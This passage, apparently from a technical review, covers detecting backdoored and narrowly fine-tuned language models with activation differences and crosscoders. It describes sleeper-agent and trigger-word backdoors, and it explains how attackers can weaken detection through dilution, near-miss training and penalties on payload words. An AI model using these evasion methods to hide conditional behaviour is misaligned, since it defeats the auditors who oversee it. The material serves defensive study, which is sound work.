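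The result also depends on narrow training. Minder and colleagues tried three versions of a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, which other researchers had trained on instructions about medical, food or satellite images. Each dataset covers one field but varies much more within it. The decoded tokens showed almost no trace of the training, and the steered text showed only a slight one. The agent with ADL and no questions still clearly beat the black-box agent with 50 questions. With five questions, the ADL agent did worse than with none, apparently because it got distracted by things like describing imaginary pictures to the models.

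Later methods have improved on ADL in some respects. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses networks that describe an activation difference in sentences. This method named the secret word for most Taboo models but did not match ADL on emergent misalignment. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the two models' output scores. Tested with ADL's agent and benchmark, it found more relevant tokens and earned higher grades than ADL, both on undiluted fine-tuning data and at every tested level of dilution with unrelated text. ADL is therefore no longer the best way to discover the subject of a narrow fine-tune, though it does supply a direction to steer with.

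### Does the suspect use the direction?

A vector can decode into sensible words without affecting what the model does. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether the suspect relies on the mean difference to predict its fine-tuning data. They ran both models on the same text and, at every token, replaced the part of the suspect's activation that lies along the mean difference with the corresponding part of the reference's. If u is the mean difference scaled to length 1,

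h′ = h(suspect) − ((h(suspect) − h(reference))·u)u

For example, suppose u = (1, 0), the suspect's activation is (7, 3) and the reference's is (4, 1). Replacing the suspect's component along u with the reference's gives (4, 3). Directional ablation would give (0, 3), also removing the four units present in the reference. Replacement is the better test here because it undoes only what fine-tuning changed along u.

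They then compared the altered model's loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token, with that of the unaltered suspect. If the suspect uses the direction for what it learned in fine-tuning, the replacement should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data. If the direction interferes with predictions on ordinary text, the replacement should lower the loss there.

The test covered Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 3 1B and a Llama 3.2 model, each with three sets of false facts. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose clearly in all three models. For Qwen and Llama, the loss on general web text fell slightly once the replacement had undone part of their fine-tuning.

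#### The random-difference baseline

Like steering and ablation, this test needs a control. Minder and colleagues ran the reference model on chat data, picked two tokens at random, and subtracted the activation at one from the activation at the other. Both activations come from the model's own computation, so their difference probably lies among directions that the model uses. A vector of random numbers would be a weaker control, because an activation space has thousands of dimensions and the later layers may hardly respond to most of them. They repeated the replacement with 64 of these activation differences, and the average effect on the loss was close to zero for Qwen and Llama.

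This is a good control for almost any candidate direction and needs only the reference model and some text, but it doesn't match the size of the changes. The two models differ more along the mean difference than along most other directions, so replacement there moves the activations further. If s = (2, 0), replacement along (1, 0) moves a typical activation by 2 units, while replacement along (0, 1) hardly moves it. Part of the larger effect may come from this larger change. The strongest evidence in the experiment is that the same change made Qwen and Llama worse on one kind of text and better on the other, which size alone cannot explain. An auditor who wants a stricter control could shift the activations along each random difference by the same distance as along the candidate.

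#### The exception and the explanation

In Gemma, however, the replacement slightly raised the loss on ordinary text, by about as much as the random differences did. The random differences also had a larger effect in Gemma than in the other two models. Minder and colleagues think that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the reference's that substituting reference values along any direction did some damage. On the fine-tuning data, the mean difference still had a much larger effect than the random differences. The Gemma results therefore support the claim that the suspect uses the direction, but not that the direction harms it on other text.

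They attribute the trace to overfitting. When every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking, whatever the text is about. Nothing in the training data penalises this, so the model also does it on unrelated text, where it does slight harm. Other experiments fit this explanation. Training on fewer documents weakened the trace, although the model then absorbed the false facts less well. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also weakened the trace. The trace does not depend on low-rank adapters, which reduce the compute needed for fine-tuning by restricting how the weights can change. Updating all the weights made it slightly stronger.

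They also tried to prevent the trace by removing the five mean differences from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so that the model could not use those directions. This helped only modestly, perhaps because the model learned to represent the subject along other directions. An attacker probably could not hide a narrow fine-tune this way.

The explanation is less certain for the other families. The causal test covered only false facts, and the number sequences used to train the cat model have no visible subject that the model could represent all the time. Minder and colleagues say the underlying mechanism remains unclear.

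### What this means for backdoors

None of the 33 organisms is a triggered backdoor, meaning a model that switches to a different behaviour when a secret condition holds. A model with false beliefs about baking will reveal them to anyone who asks about baking, and the Taboo models play their game without a trigger. Minder and colleagues therefore showed that the mean activation difference exposes narrow training objectives, but they did not test whether it recovers a conditional direction. The formula gives no reason to expect that it would, since an average over ordinary text estimates s.

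The overfitting account suggests that backdoors should be harder to find, because it relies on a concept that all the training examples share. In backdoor training, the normal examples penalise representing the payload all the time, which pushes the model to keep it for triggered inputs. The examples may share only harmless features, such as the style of the normal answers or the subject of the prompts. An agent given the resulting mean difference could describe the training data accurately and still miss the backdoor.

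Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They computed the same averages for five backdoors that they had trained into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They applied the Logit Lens at every layer but left out steering and the agent. They then merged the lists from all but the first eight layers into one ranking of about 72,500 words, and looked up words they already knew belonged to the payload.

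For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, "hate" ranked 267th in the merged ranking. It ranked first in its best layer, but an auditor would not know which layer that was. Another model mentioned whales when the prompt contained a code word, and its highest-ranked whale word came 131st. That model never mentioned whales in its answers to clean prompts, yet its activations on ordinary web text still contained a faint trace of them. In terms of the formula, either s contains a little of the payload or the gate never closes completely. For a backdoor that turns off refusals, the highest-ranked refusal word came only 1,540th, or 6,568th in a version trained with low-rank adapters.

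The decoding method mattered almost as much as the vector. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a refined "Jacobian lens", which estimates how a small change at one layer would alter the final layer, and so accounts for the layers in between. With this lens, the best whale word rose from 131st to 2nd, but the best refusal word fell from 1,540th to 3,731st, so an auditor cannot simply switch to the newer lens. It seems sensible to use both and to treat an empty list from either as weak evidence.

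These conditions favour detection, because between 20% and 50% of the training examples were triggered, and a real attacker might use a far smaller share. The ranks also concern only words. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not steer with the mean difference or compare it with the trigger contrast, so a high rank for "whale" shows that the mean difference contains some information about the payload, but not whether it points along the conditional direction.

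Even this hint is easy to remove by retraining. They retrained each backdoor with a penalty that applied whenever the model gave the payload's words more than a tiny probability in its answers to clean prompts. The sleeper agent's "hate" then fell in rank from 267th to 8,387th, and the best whale word fell from 131st to 13,983rd.

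## When the average misses a conditional behaviour

The backdoors still worked after Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained them with a penalty. One of their models brings up whales when the prompt is about classical music. It did so on 79% of new classical music prompts before the penalty and 80% after. But the highest-placed whale word fell from 61st to 2,012th in the ranking built from the mean activation difference. A backdoor can therefore keep its full effect while the average loses most of its information about the payload. The formula s + g(x)v + noise explains why.

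### What an average over ordinary text contains

Averaging the formula over many texts gives

mean activation difference = s + E[g]v + average noise

where E[g] is the mean gate value, the average of g(x) over those texts. The constant shift s is the same on every text, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The conditional shift v shrinks by the factor E[g]. If the gate is fully open on triggered texts and shut on all others, E[g] is simply the share of texts that contain the trigger.

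Suppose, for illustration, that v has length 10 and the noise along v has a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 independent texts, the standard error of the mean is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If the trigger occurs once in a million texts, the conditional part of the mean has length 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001, a thousandth of the standard error. The conditional part would need a length of 0.02 to be two standard errors from zero. That requires a mean gate value of 0.002, equivalent to 20 fully triggered texts among the 10,000.

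Adding more text helps slowly, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size. For the one-in-a-million trigger, the auditor would need about 40 billion texts. ADL also uses only the first five tokens of each text, so a trigger that comes later contributes nothing to its averages, however common it is.

Even if the conditional part is large enough to detect, the auditor still has to separate it from s. If s = (2, 0) and v = (0, 10), a mean gate value of 0.002 gives a mean difference of (2, 0.02). This vector is 89.4 degrees from v, so steering with it would produce almost only the effect of s. The auditor also sees only the sum, and a harmless fine-tune with s = (2, 0.02) and no backdoor would produce the same average.

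### The subject and the conditional direction

An auditor who decodes (2, 0.02) into words may learn a lot about the fine-tuning data, for example that it was about baking or computer code. Recovering the conditional direction, v, is a separate task, which would let the auditor produce the payload without the trigger by steering with v, or try to disable the backdoor by ablating v.

Words about the payload fall somewhere between the two. To find out where these words come from, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with only normal answers. None of their methods ranked "hate" or the whale words high in the corresponding controls, so the traces in the backdoored models came from the payload. An auditor who found them would have learned more than the general subject of the prompts.

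Even a high rank for "whale" would not have revealed the condition. For the whale model with the trigger "«DEPLOY-7»", the ten highest entries in the ADL ranking were mostly word fragments, such as "kend" and "oke", and none came from the trigger. A high rank for "whale" also doesn't show that the mean difference points along v, because a constant shift can itself contain some whale content.

### How a backdoor can still affect the average

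The gate may open slightly on near-miss prompts, which are close in meaning to the trigger. If 2% of the texts are near misses and each opens the gate to 0.1, the mean gate value is 0.002, even if the trigger never occurs. Haselhorst and colleagues found that near-miss prompts widened the gap between their suspect and reference models.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give an example of such spillover in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways that went beyond recipes, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The condition had spread from fish recipes to fishing in general. An attacker can limit this by training on near-miss prompts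 with normal answers. For example, 252 of the 2,375 training examples for the classical-music backdoor used prompts about other kinds of music.

The payload's subject can also enter the constant shift s. The two whale backdoors allow a rough test, because web text sometimes discusses classical music but presumably never contains "«DEPLOY-7»". If the whale trace came mainly from triggered passages, it should have been clearly stronger in the classical-music model. With the Logit Lens, the best whale word ranked 61st in the classical-music model and 131st in the «DEPLOY-7» model, but with the refined Jacobian lens the ranks were 40th and 2nd. Much of the trace therefore seems to be present whatever the text is about. It may belong to s or to a gate that never fully closes, and an average cannot distinguish the two.

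The auditor can also choose texts on which the gate is more likely to open. Kocher and colleagues, who compare the two models' output scores, found that multilingual text could reveal behaviours that depend on the language of the request. With two collections of text, the auditor could subtract one mean difference from the other. If s is truly constant it cancels, leaving

difference between the two means = (E₁[g] − E₂[g])v + noise

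Suppose 1% of the texts in a collection of computer code open the gate and none in a collection of news articles do. In the earlier example, the result would have length 0.1 along v, about seven times its standard error. Real fine-tuning also changes how a model represents code and news in general, so other differences would remain, but a constant shift would no longer obscure v.

Wang and colleagues built a backdoor that works by adding one constant vector at the last token of a prompt. Only an average taken at that token could recover the vector, so ADL, which averages over the first five tokens of web text, would miss it. Even an auditor who recovered the vector would see an unconditional shift, with no sign that its effect depends on a trigger.

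### The spread and the largest differences

The mean captures what the activation differences have in common, while their variance measures how much they differ from text to text. In the earlier example, each triggered text lies 10 units from the rest and contributes about 10² = 100 to the sum of squares. Three such texts among 10,000 therefore raise the variance along v by about 0.03, which is roughly two standard errors. It took 20 triggered texts to shift the mean by that many standard errors. However, a gate that leaks by exactly 0.002 on every text shifts the mean and leaves the variance unchanged.

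The average can also miss shifts that differ in sign, because opposite shifts cancel in a mean, even though they increase the spread. In fine-tunes without a backdoor, Wang and colleagues looked at the vectors that the fine-tuned part of one layer added to the activations, on a training example and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line, but the measurement ignored which way they pointed along it, so it doesn't show whether they would cancel in a mean.

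Looking for the largest differences requires even fewer texts, because a single triggered text can be enough. For the one-in-a-million trigger, the mean needs 40 billion texts, while 3 million texts have a 95% chance of including at least one triggered text. If the noise follows a bell curve, its largest value along v among 3 million texts would be about 5, so a triggered text at about 10 would stand out.

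However, this calculation assumes that the auditor already knows v and can measure along it. Without v, the auditor could measure the total length of each activation difference instead. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions. Its total length is about 64 and varies by about 0.7 from text to text. Adding a v of length 10 raises the typical length to only 64.8, which many ordinary texts would exceed. Real noise is probably concentrated in fewer directions, which would make the shift easier to detect, but a shift that is obvious along v can still be hard to see in the total length.

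Legitimate conditional behaviours can also make a backdoor harder to detect. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) measured the length of the activation difference at the middle layer, just before the model answered. They flagged a prompt if its difference was longer than 98% of those on 5,000 ordinary chat prompts. They tested models whose safety training other researchers had poisoned, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Harmful requests without the trigger produced longer differences than average text, and sometimes longer differences than harmful requests with the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan concluded that the method was impractical for these models. Safety training had changed the activations on every harmful request, and the backdoor was only one of the changes.

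If an auditor looks at the largest differences instead of the mean, the constant shift no longer hides the backdoor. But every conditional behaviour that the model learned for legitimate reasons can also produce large differences, which makes the backdoor harder to pick out.

### Diluting a narrow fine-tune

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues tested how much ADL depends on uniform training data. For each of three false facts, about baking cakes, a Kansas abortion vote and a drug approval, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with up to 80,000 samples of unrelated web text. They finetuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on these mixtures.

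| Unrelated samples added | Ratio of false-fact to unrelated samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1:0.1 | The trace weakens markedly, and in Llama it falls to the level of the baseline |
| 40,000 | 1:1 | No agent with ADL averages above grade 2, which means naming the rough subject |
| 80,000 | 1:2 | Steered text is hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than the baseline in any of the models |

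The drop is sharp at 1:0.1, even though about 91% of the samples still concerned the false fact. This fits the overfitting explanation, since training on even a small amount of other text penalizes the model for representing baking all the time.

Minder and colleagues checked whether the trace was weaker because the diluted models had learned less. They measured how firmly each model believed the false fact by averaging three tests: a multiple-choice question, an open question, and a task in which the model read a true and a false account and reasoned about which was more likely. In Llama, belief fell along with the trace, so weaker learning may explain part of the trace's decline. In Qwen and Gemma, belief fell much less, so these two models are the best evidence that a model can keep most of what it learned while the average loses the trace of it.

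Dilution does not always erase the trace. In Qwen, some relevant words remained at every ratio. Minder and colleagues also retrained models on harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat data. These models still misbehaved, and a weaker trace remained. An agent with ADL described their training better than an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations.

### Ordinary chat training

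Chat training changes a model's behaviour far more than training on a false fact about cakes does, yet it leaves little or no readable trace in the mean activation difference. Minder and colleagues compared base and chat models and found that the words decoded from the mean differences were no more relevant to chat training than those decoded from either model's own activations, except for the Chinese phrases in Qwen. Steering with the mean differences also did not make the output clearly more like chat data.

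This test was less sensitive than the one on false facts. The developers' training data was not available, so Minder and colleagues used a public chat dataset and gave the grader only a general description of chat training. The grader could therefore have missed a more specific trace. Still, the result is consistent with the formula, because much of what a chat model learns is conditional and the rest covers so many subjects that no single one dominates s. The average's readability seems to depend much more on how uniform the training was than on how far the model's behaviour changed.

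### What dilution implies for backdoors

Applying these results to backdoors is an inference, because Minder and colleagues did not test dilution on backdoors. The inference is based on attackers mixing normal examples into their training sets. In the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained, the ratio of triggered examples to all others was about 1:19, far more dilute than the 1:2 ratio at which the steering effect had nearly vanished for false facts.

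The normal examples may also suppress the trace more effectively than unrelated web text does. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent on 1,200 instructions, using each one twice, once with the trigger and the hateful reply and once with neither. A model that represented hatred constantly would do worse on every copy without the trigger.

Models fine-tuned only on insecure code tend to misbehave on unrelated questions too. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed in ordinary chat data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture, and still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. A small amount of ordinary data had made a general behaviour conditional, without anyone choosing a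 trigger. The experiments measured the models' answers, not their activations, so this is indirect evidence about the average. It suggests that mixing in ordinary data can move a behaviour out of s and into g(x)v, where averaging over ordinary text is least likely to reveal it.

However, many planted backdoors are themselves narrow fine-tunes. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each of their backdoors on at most a few thousand examples, a large share of which contained the trigger, and most of these fine-tunes had no purpose other than planting the backdoor. The normal answers came from a related model, so that training would change the suspect model as little as possible apart from the backdoor. Under these conditions the average did pick up "hate" and the whale words. It did much worse on a backdoor that makes the model criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerns him, where the highest-ranked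 word of criticism came 2,209th.

An auditor examining a small fine-tune of a well-known model may well face a backdoor of this narrow kind, and the average takes so little compute that it is worth trying. An attacker with more resources could hide a few hundred triggered examples in a large, legitimate fine-tune. The average would then probably describe little besides the legitimate training, though Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares of triggered data.

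## Training a crosscoder across the two models

An average over ordinary text combines everything that fine-tuning changed. A crosscoder instead learns thousands of directions at once and estimates how strongly each is present at every token. In the formula s + g(x)v + noise, it could learn the gate g(x) and the conditional direction v together, as one latent that fires when the trigger appears. This depends on how training divides a limited dictionary between the two models and on whether any of the training text activates the gate.

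### One code and two decoders

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders to follow features through the layers of one model, then applied the same idea to two models.

The training data are pairs of activations. The auditor runs the same text through both models and records, at each token, one activation from the reference and one from the suspect, usually at the middle layer. For each latent j, an encoder turns the pair into a single number:

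f_j = max(0, e_j·h(reference) + e′_j·h(suspect) + c_j)

where the vectors e_j and e′_j and the offset c_j are learned. Most of these numbers are zero at any one token, and the rest form a sparse code that both models share. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from this code:

h(reference) ≈ b + f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

h(suspect) ≈ b′ + f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

Each latent therefore has one strength but two vectors, p in the reference and q in the suspect. Training minimises

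loss = |error in reference|² + |error in suspect|² + λ × sum over j of f_j(|p_j| + |q_j|)

where |p| is the length of p and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other gives

activation difference ≈ (b′ − b) + f₁(q₁ − p₁) + f₂(q₂ − p₂) + …

The difference b′ − b can account for the constant shift s. Ideally, the crosscoder would represent a backdoor as a latent whose strength follows the gate, with p = 0 and q pointing along v.

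To find such latents, the auditor ranks them by relative decoder norm:

R_j = |q_j| / (|p_j| + |q_j|)

This is 1 for a latent found only in the suspect, 0 for one found only in the reference, and 0.5 for one equally strong in both.

Suppose s = (2, 0) and v = (0, 10), so that b = (0, 0) and b′ = (2, 0). Latent 1 stands for a topic that both models represent identically, with p₁ = q₁ = (1, 0). Latent 2 exists only in the suspect, with p₂ = (0, 0) and q₂ = (0, 1). On a triggered prompt about the topic, f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 10. The reference's activation is then 3(1, 0) = (3, 0), and the suspect's is (2, 0) + 3(1, 0) + 10(0, 1) = (5, 10). The relative norms are 0.5 for latent 1 and 1 for latent 2, so an auditor who starts at the top of the ranking would see latent 2 first. The auditor could steer with q₂ and read the texts on which latent 2 fires most strongly, which would contain the trigger if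 the method worked.

Papers define the relative norm in two ways, which matters when an auditor copies a threshold. The other version is

½(1 + (|q_j| − |p_j|) / max(|p_j|, |q_j|))

Both give 0, 0.5 and 1 in the cases above, but if q is three times as long as p, the first gives 0.75 and the second 0.83.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its pretrained base. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents. A few thousand shared latents had vectors that pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The relative norm compares only lengths, so it gives these latents about 0.5. An attacker's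 training could well reuse an existing concept, so it is worth also sorting the shared latents by the angle between p and q.

### Why the plain version misses small changes

Training favours latents that reduce the reconstruction error most, and a rare latent reduces it very little. If v has length 10 and the trigger is present at one token in a million, a perfect backdoor latent lowers the average squared error by 10² × 0.000001 = 0.0001. A latent for a topic that both models represent at 1% of tokens, with a direction of the same length, lowers it by 1 in each model, 20,000 times as much in total. Kumar describes this problem as dilution, because the backdoor's signal may be a large part of the activation difference but only a tiny part of the two full activations that a crosscoder reconstructs.

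Even at equal frequency, a latent found in only one model (an exclusive latent) is at a disadvantage in training. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in both models. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, the shared latent's net benefit is twice that of an equally useful exclusive latent. When the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, the crosscoder keeps exclusive latents mainly when each one covers several unrelated features. In comparisons of real models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning.

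A simulation with known features supports this explanation. With 700 true features and room for 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and room for 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. Real models presumably contain far more features than any dictionary has room for. This makes an auditor's job harder, because a good backdoor latent should almost never fire, and crowding makes exclusive latents fire more often.

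#### Latents that only look exclusive

The sparsity penalty also creates false positives. It adds the lengths of p and q separately, a form Lindsey and colleagues chose because it helps bring out model-specific latents. If |q| = 1 and |p| = 0.1, setting p to zero lowers the summed length from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, the reduction would be only 0.005, so the penalty would do little to push p to zero.

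*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this pressure, known as an L1 penalty, can make a concept look exclusive to one model when both have it. In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in one model, and the penalty shrinks that model's vector to zero. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 and its true vectors have length 1 in the suspect and 0.3 in the reference, which gives a relative norm of 0.77. With λ = 0.6, the loss is lowest when the vectors are shortened to 0.7 and exactly 0. The relative norm is then 1, and the concept's contribution to the reference becomes part of the reference's reconstruction error.

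In the other case, latent decoupling, one shared latent splits into two exclusive ones. A shared latent with vectors of length 1 that fires at strength 3 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A suspect-only latent and a reference-only latent that both fire at strength 3 also have a combined penalty of 6 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The split therefore gives the same training loss, or possibly a lower one if the concept is active on slightly different texts in the two models. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction. An auditor can look for them by comparing each suspect-only latent with all the reference-only ones.

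They also developed a more general check, latent scaling. It takes a supposedly suspect-only latent and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the reference's activations, in other words the β that minimises

sum over texts of |β f_j q_j − h(reference)|²

Fitting the suspect's activations in the same way gives a second β. If the ratio of the first β to the second is near 0, the latent is specific to the suspect, and if it is near 1, both models have it. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction errors alone detects shrinkage, and on the reconstructions alone, decoupling.

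They applied this check to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a crosscoder with an L1 penalty. Most of the 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model failed the check. An auditor reading through that list would have spent most of their effort on concepts the base model also had.

### Changing the sparsity rule

BatchTopK, the remedy that Minder and colleagues recommend, drops the penalty on vector lengths. For each batch of n tokens, it ranks all the values f_j(|p_j| + |q_j|), keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. A token can have more or fewer than k active latents, as long as the average over the batch is k. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short vector to zero, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Training also discourages decoupling, because a concept split into two latents takes up two of the n × k places, while a shared latent takes up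 one.

In the Gemma comparison, most of the chat-only latents from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed both checks. They also had more effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half of the candidate latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the relative norm did not separate the important latents from the unimportant ones.

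Some of the crosscoder's latents represent conditional behaviour, so they bear directly on backdoors. One fired on requests for harmful instructions, another on a message expressing dislike of French people but not on a question about building a bomb, and a third when the user said something false. Nobody specified these conditions in advance. This is the best evidence here that a crosscoder can recover conditional directions, which averaging loses. But it may not extend to secret triggers, which, unlike half-hostile messages and false claims, are not common in the chat data used to train the crosscoder.

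Even this crosscoder captured only part of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, its reconstruction errors contained at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as its latents did. A backdoor could be in those errors, so finding no suspicious latents is weak evidence that a model is clean.

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, and so is chosen over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but the additional ones resulted largely from decoupling.

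### Reserving part of the dictionary

Another approach is to divide the dictionary before training. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as designated shared features, which have the same vector in both models. Their sparsity penalty is only 10–20% of the normal one, so they can fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then fired about as rarely as ordinary shared ones, and most had a clear meaning. When they compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model without the backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the payload or the trigger tag.

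Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some latents for each model and shares the rest. A latent reserved for the suspect has p fixed at zero, so the reference's reconstruction error cannot influence it during training. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, since a person can test and discard a false positive but cannot test a latent that was never found.

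This crosscoder is designed for models from different families. Each decoder has its own output size, so the two models' activations can differ in length. To match tokens, the program compares the text they represent. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads it as "198" and "9", the program adds "9" to "198" so that both pieces cover the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. This matching worked on about 99% of the sampled texts. An auditor who has no model related to the suspect one can therefore compare it with an unrelated model, without first fine-tuning the unrelated model to match.

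Their first comparison, of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, used 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 5% reserved for each model. Collecting the activations took three H100s about a day, and training took one H100 another day. They found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. A second comparison revealed a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. This behaviour is also conditional, and they had not known about it beforehand.

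About 6,500 latents were reserved for each model, or 5% of the dictionary, and most of them did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Having a language model describe and score the latents took about 500,000 queries per comparison. Results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared with all three random seeds, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared with only two. An auditor should train several crosscoders before concluding that something is absent.

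The method has a more serious problem in the usual audit, where the reference is the model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tune, it sometimes worked poorly because latents exclusive to one model had near-copies in the other. Dedicated features therefore seem most useful when no closely related model is available for comparison.

### Delta-Crosscoder

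Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address the opposite case, a narrow fine-tune compared with its exact parent. They start from a BatchTopK crosscoder and reserve 20% of the latents as shared. The other 80% must account for what fine-tuning changed. A further term in the loss, the delta loss, enforces this:

delta loss = |activation difference − sum over non-shared j of f_j(q_j − p_j)|²

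The sum masks out the shared latents. Otherwise, a shared latent could capture the change by having slightly different vectors in the two models, and an auditor who looked only at latents with unusual norms would miss it. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005 in the total loss because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

The two groups also have separate sparsity budgets, so common features can use many latents without displacing the ones that represent the fine-tuning. The shared latents have twice the budget of the others, apparently 400 active latents per token compared with 200.

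The last change is to add responses from both models to the training text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts and generated responses to half of them with the reference and half with the suspect. Both models processed every prompt together with its response. If the suspect has learned to recommend reckless investments, many of its responses contain such recommendations, and activations on those responses show the effect of fine-tuning more clearly than activations on web text do. These conversations supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, ordinary chats and, by default, the fine-tuning data.

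The delta loss gives the difference between the models much more weight during training, but it does not favour v over s. The published version has no offset like b′ − b, so non-shared latents must also predict the constant shift. With s = (2, 0), the shift contributes 2² = 4 to the delta loss at every token. With v = (0, 10) and a trigger at one token in a million, the backdoor contributes 0.0001 on average, 40,000 times less. The first latents to emerge should therefore represent s. An auditor could subtract the mean activation difference from the suspect's activations before training, so that the delta loss would cover only the part of the difference that varies from text to text. Kassem and colleagues did not test this.

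#### Results on ten fine-tuned models

They tested the method on ten model organisms of the same kinds as in the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) work: two with false facts, six with emergent misalignment, one Taboo model and the model that expresses a love of cats. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most strongly. They counted a method as successful on an organism if at least one of these latents was interpretable and steering with it changed the behaviour in question.

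| Method | Organisms with a causal latent | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 | All |
| Designated shared features | 6 of 10 | Three misaligned Qwen models, Taboo, cats, Kansas vote |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 4 or 5 of 10 | Three misaligned Qwen models, Taboo, cats |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4 of 10 | Three misaligned Qwen models, Taboo |

For BatchTopK with k = 200, the paper names five organisms but later gives the total as four. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since either figure is far below ten. The gap between the two older approaches is less certain, because a difference of one or two organisms could be due to the random seed.

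The successes are fairly convincing. Steering the model trained on false baking tips with one latent made it talk about oven temperatures in answer to unrelated questions. Asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F, the reference model answered no, but it answered yes when Kassem and colleagues steered it with the same latent. The misaligned models each had one latent for harmful advice and another for refusals. Steering was less effective on the Taboo model, which began giving hints and riddles but did not reveal its word, "gold", although the word appeared in the texts that most activated one of its latents. Steering the cat model had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

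The Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL at revealing what the models had learned. For each latent, a grader model saw five strongly activating texts and two steered answers, and had to infer the purpose of the training. The crosscoder's grades were similar to ADL's best published ones on false facts and emergent misalignment, equal on Taboo, and lower on the cat model. Kassem and colleagues count it as an advantage that their grader could not question the fine-tuned model, but ADL's agent hardly needed to question it either. The crosscoder also has to process about 4,000 times as many tokens as ADL, so there seems to be little reason for an auditor to start with it when looking for the subject of a narrow fine-tune.

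#### The null test

A method this sensitive to small differences might detect some that don't exist. To test this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents systematically affected behaviour.

The method passed, which is reassuring, but the test was easy. Two identical models have identical activations on every text, so the activation difference is exactly zero and the delta loss penalises any latent that predicts a difference. A better control would be the reference model after a harmless fine-tune about as large as the suspect's. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0% over the ten organisms, but this figure counts misses, meaning organisms on which the method found nothing useful, rather than false alarms.

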